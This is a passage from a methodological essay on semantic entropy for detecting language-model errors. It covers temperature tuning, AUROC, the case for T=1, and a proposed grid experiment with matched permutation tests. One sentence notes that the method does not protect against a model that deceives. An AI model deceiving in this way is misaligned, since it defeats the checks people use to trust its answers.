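The analogy fails in two ways. Changing the sampling temperature can reverse which of two questions looks more uncertain, while correcting a thermometer's scale doesn't change which of two rooms is warmer. A thermometer is also calibrated against reference points separate from whatever it will later measure. Someone who chooses the sampling temperature by its AUROC and then cites that AUROC as evidence has used the same errors for calibration and testing. This reply works only if a setting fitted on some questions also succeeds on others, and if there is a rule, stated in advance, for when to refit it.

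**A moderate loss isn't a failure.** Many useful instruments work less well outside the conditions they were designed for, and semantic entropy kept most of its advantage over chance even at a random temperature. But whether a loss is moderate depends on how well the alternatives perform. If semantic entropy's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.70 in a new domain where answer length alone reaches 0.71, the 0.70 is no evidence that the score measures uncertainty. Anyone who defends the measure this way has to set the largest acceptable loss before seeing the results and show that the score still beats simple alternatives at the transferred setting.

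**The domain may have changed the link between uncertainty and error.** This happened in the example with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.17. But one could excuse any low AUROC this way, by saying that the score measured uncertainty correctly and that uncertainty didn't lead to errors.

This reply can be tested with evidence about the uncertainty that doesn't come from errors. An experimenter could train a small model on invented facts, with 70% of the documents giving one birth year for a fictional person and 30% giving another. If the model learns these proportions, which the experimenter can check from its token probabilities, its semantic entropy at a temperature of 1 should be about 0.61. The experimenter could vary the proportions and check that the score follows, then do the same with facts in a medical or legal style. If the score followed the proportions in every style but failed to predict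 errors in one of them, that would support the reply.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones, so it misses a misconception that the model repeats every time. Kuhn and colleagues likewise say that their method does not protect against a model that deceives.

But if "consistent" just means that the samples agree, the score will succeed by definition. Take the earlier case in which 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones score zero and the positive scores contain no information. Removing the wrong answers that score zero, on the grounds that they were never the target, raises AUROC from 0.65 to 0.95. The reply therefore works only if there is some other way to identify consistent errors, such as a list of common misconceptions written before the experiment, or false claims that appear often in the training data. Even then, a user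 who relies on the score will still receive those errors.

### Whether a temperature of 1 is special

One way to avoid tuning is to fix the temperature at 1, on the argument that only this setting measures the model's own uncertainty. Training adjusts the model's raw scores so that its probabilities at $T=1$ fit the training text, and any other temperature gives a distribution that training didn't aim for. Kuhn and colleagues state that the samples must come from the model's distribution over sentences, $p(s\mid x)$, but they got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5.

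If a temperature of 0.5 really does predict errors better, the entropy of the distribution at $T=1$ isn't the best predictor. It may still measure something, but imperfect training may lead the model to give small probabilities to many answers, which would add to the entropy without helping to predict errors. The AUROC at 0.5 therefore isn't direct evidence about uncertainty at 1. Someone making a claim about uncertainty at 1 would have to report the result at 1, or explain why the sharper distribution better describes the model's uncertainty.

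Others reject the idea of a single correct temperature. Ilia and Aziz define a language model as a neural network together with a procedure for sampling from it, so the same network sampled at temperatures 0.5 and 1 is two models, each with its own uncertainty. Herbold and Lemmerich take a similar view. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) compares changing the temperature to Monte Carlo dropout, which creates several versions of a network by randomly switching off parts of it. The spread of their outputs is then treated as uncertainty. The comparison is loose because dropout changes the network's calculations, while temperature leaves the order of the candidate tokens unchanged at every step.

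On this view, the natural choice is the temperature at which people use the model. A company whose chatbot runs at 0.7 might care how much the answers vary at 0.7. But a system that always picks the most likely token would have an entropy of zero for every question, including those it gets wrong. Anyone who wants to call such a system uncertain needs to refer to a distribution other than the one it answers from, and $T=1$ is the obvious candidate.

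Training after the initial text-prediction stage makes this less obvious. Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automated graders prefer. The resulting probabilities at $T=1$ needn't match how often anything occurs in text. If this further training doubled every raw score, the new model at $T=1$ would have the same distribution as the original at $T=0.5$. Two papers that both used a temperature of 1, one with each model, would then have sampled from distributions of quite different sharpness. In practice, training doesn't scale every score by the same factor, so no single temperature would restore the original distribution, but Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that instruction training makes answers more concentrated.

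This objection weakens the claim that probabilities at $T=1$ are the model's beliefs about the world, but it doesn't make all temperatures equal. The further training changes the network itself, so the probabilities at $T=1$ are still those of the finished model, whereas a user chooses any other temperature afterwards. Using $T=1$ is also a good practical choice because it leaves the experimenter nothing to search over. That makes a high AUROC more convincing, but it doesn't show that the score measures uncertainty.

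### A test that could decide

No experiment so far combines a setting chosen on one dataset, a full range of alternatives and questions matched on the rival features. Such a test could try all 25 combinations of five temperatures (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3) and five sample counts (5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). The experimenter would fix these settings in advance, turn off top-p and top-k, and use the same grouping method throughout. Every setting would use the same graded answer to each question, generated at a temperature of 0.1, so that only the uncertainty scores could change.

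The experimenter would choose the best setting on half of the TriviaQA questions, check it on the other half, and apply it unchanged to biomedical, arithmetic and coding questions. Settings with fewer samples can reuse answers from those with more, so the whole grid needs 500 answers per question, or 500,000 for 1,000 questions. This takes a lot of compute but is feasible with a small model.

If the ranking of questions is still changing at 100 samples, the experimenter should keep sampling. Two separate batches of samples should rank the questions in nearly the same order, and that order should stay the same when the number of samples doubles. The second check is needed because two small batches can share the same bias, like the one that reversed questions A and B in the earlier example. Coding problems may need far more than 100 samples, since their entropy was still rising at 50 in Dai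 and colleagues' study.

### Reporting every setting

Social scientists deal with a similar problem by drawing a specification curve. They run every reasonable analysis of their data and plot the results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each result marked underneath. The curve shows whether an effect appears in most analyses or only in a few. For semantic entropy, it would plot the 25 AUROCs for each domain and show whether the chosen setting was typical or an outlier.

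*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) gives a small example of this kind of reporting for a related score. Its experiments measured whether entropy changed steadily in one direction over the steps of a worked solution, and compared the accuracy of solutions with and without this pattern. Each temperature used 300 problems:

| Temperature | Accuracy with a steady pattern | Accuracy without | Difference (percentage points) |
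|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70.3% | 47.3% | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.9% | 52.3% | 16.6 |
| 0.7 | 68.8% | 46.9% | 21.9 |
| 1.0 | 68.7% | 54.2% | 14.4 |

The differences have margins of about ±12 points, so all four are distinguishable from zero but not clearly from each other. The paper used a temperature of 0.7 for its main result and explains that lower temperatures underestimate uncertainty while higher ones add noise. The table doesn't support that explanation, because the largest difference is at 0.3. A reader who saw only the result at 0.7 couldn't have noticed this.

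The 25 AUROCs for a domain aren't independent, since they use the same questions and many of the same samples. To judge them together, the experimenter can shuffle the "right" and "wrong" labels among the questions, recalculate all 25 AUROCs, and take their median. Repeating this 1,000 times shows which medians to expect by chance. Each shuffle uses the same labels for every setting, so the test accounts for the overlap between settings.

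### Matching on the rival features

Shuffling the marks among all the questions would test only whether semantic entropy predicts errors at all. To test it against the rival explanations, the experimenter would group questions with similar numbers of acceptable answers, answer lengths and difficulty, then shuffle the marks only within each group. If the real AUROCs, also calculated within groups, are no better than the shuffled ones, these features could account for all of semantic entropy's ability to predict errors.

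An unsure model may add qualifications and alternatives, which makes its answers longer. Matching on the length of those answers would then remove some of the effect being studied. It would be better to ask for short answers throughout and match on the length of the reference answer, which the model can't influence. Matching on difficulty, as measured by other models, has a milder version of the same problem, because questions that make one model uncertain often make others uncertain too.

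The groups also have to contain enough questions. For a useless score tested on 500 wrong and 500 right answers, AUROC has a margin of about ±0.036 around 0.5, even before any matching. A remaining advantage of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed, so it would be wrong to report a failure to find one as evidence that none remained.

The possible results would bear on different claims:

| Result | What it counts against |
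|---|---|
| The advantage disappears within matched groups at nearly every setting, in trivia as well as elsewhere | The uncertainty reading |
| The score fails to follow known changes in the model's answer probabilities, even with many samples | The uncertainty reading |
| The setting from TriviaQA does badly in a new domain, but other settings do well there within matched groups | That setting only |
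| AUROC is near 0.5 where most errors are misconceptions from a list written in advance | Neither |
| The ranking is still changing at the largest budget, or the margins are too wide | Neither |

The first result is strong evidence against the uncertainty reading only if the matched features aren't themselves effects of the model's uncertainty. For example, if the advantage disappeared after matching questions on their difficulty for other models, the score might still measure uncertainty that all the models share. An experimenter could check this on questions that some models answer easily and others don't, where a particular model's uncertainty is most likely to differ from general difficulty.

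If the TriviaQA setting did badly in other domains but other settings did well, the pattern of good settings would help explain why. If a broad range of temperatures worked in each domain, with performance declining gradually on either side, that would suggest that the temperature chosen on TriviaQA was simply in the wrong part of the range. If instead the best temperature was 0.3 on one random half of a dataset and 1.3 on the other, the search would mostly be finding noise, and the test would need more questions.
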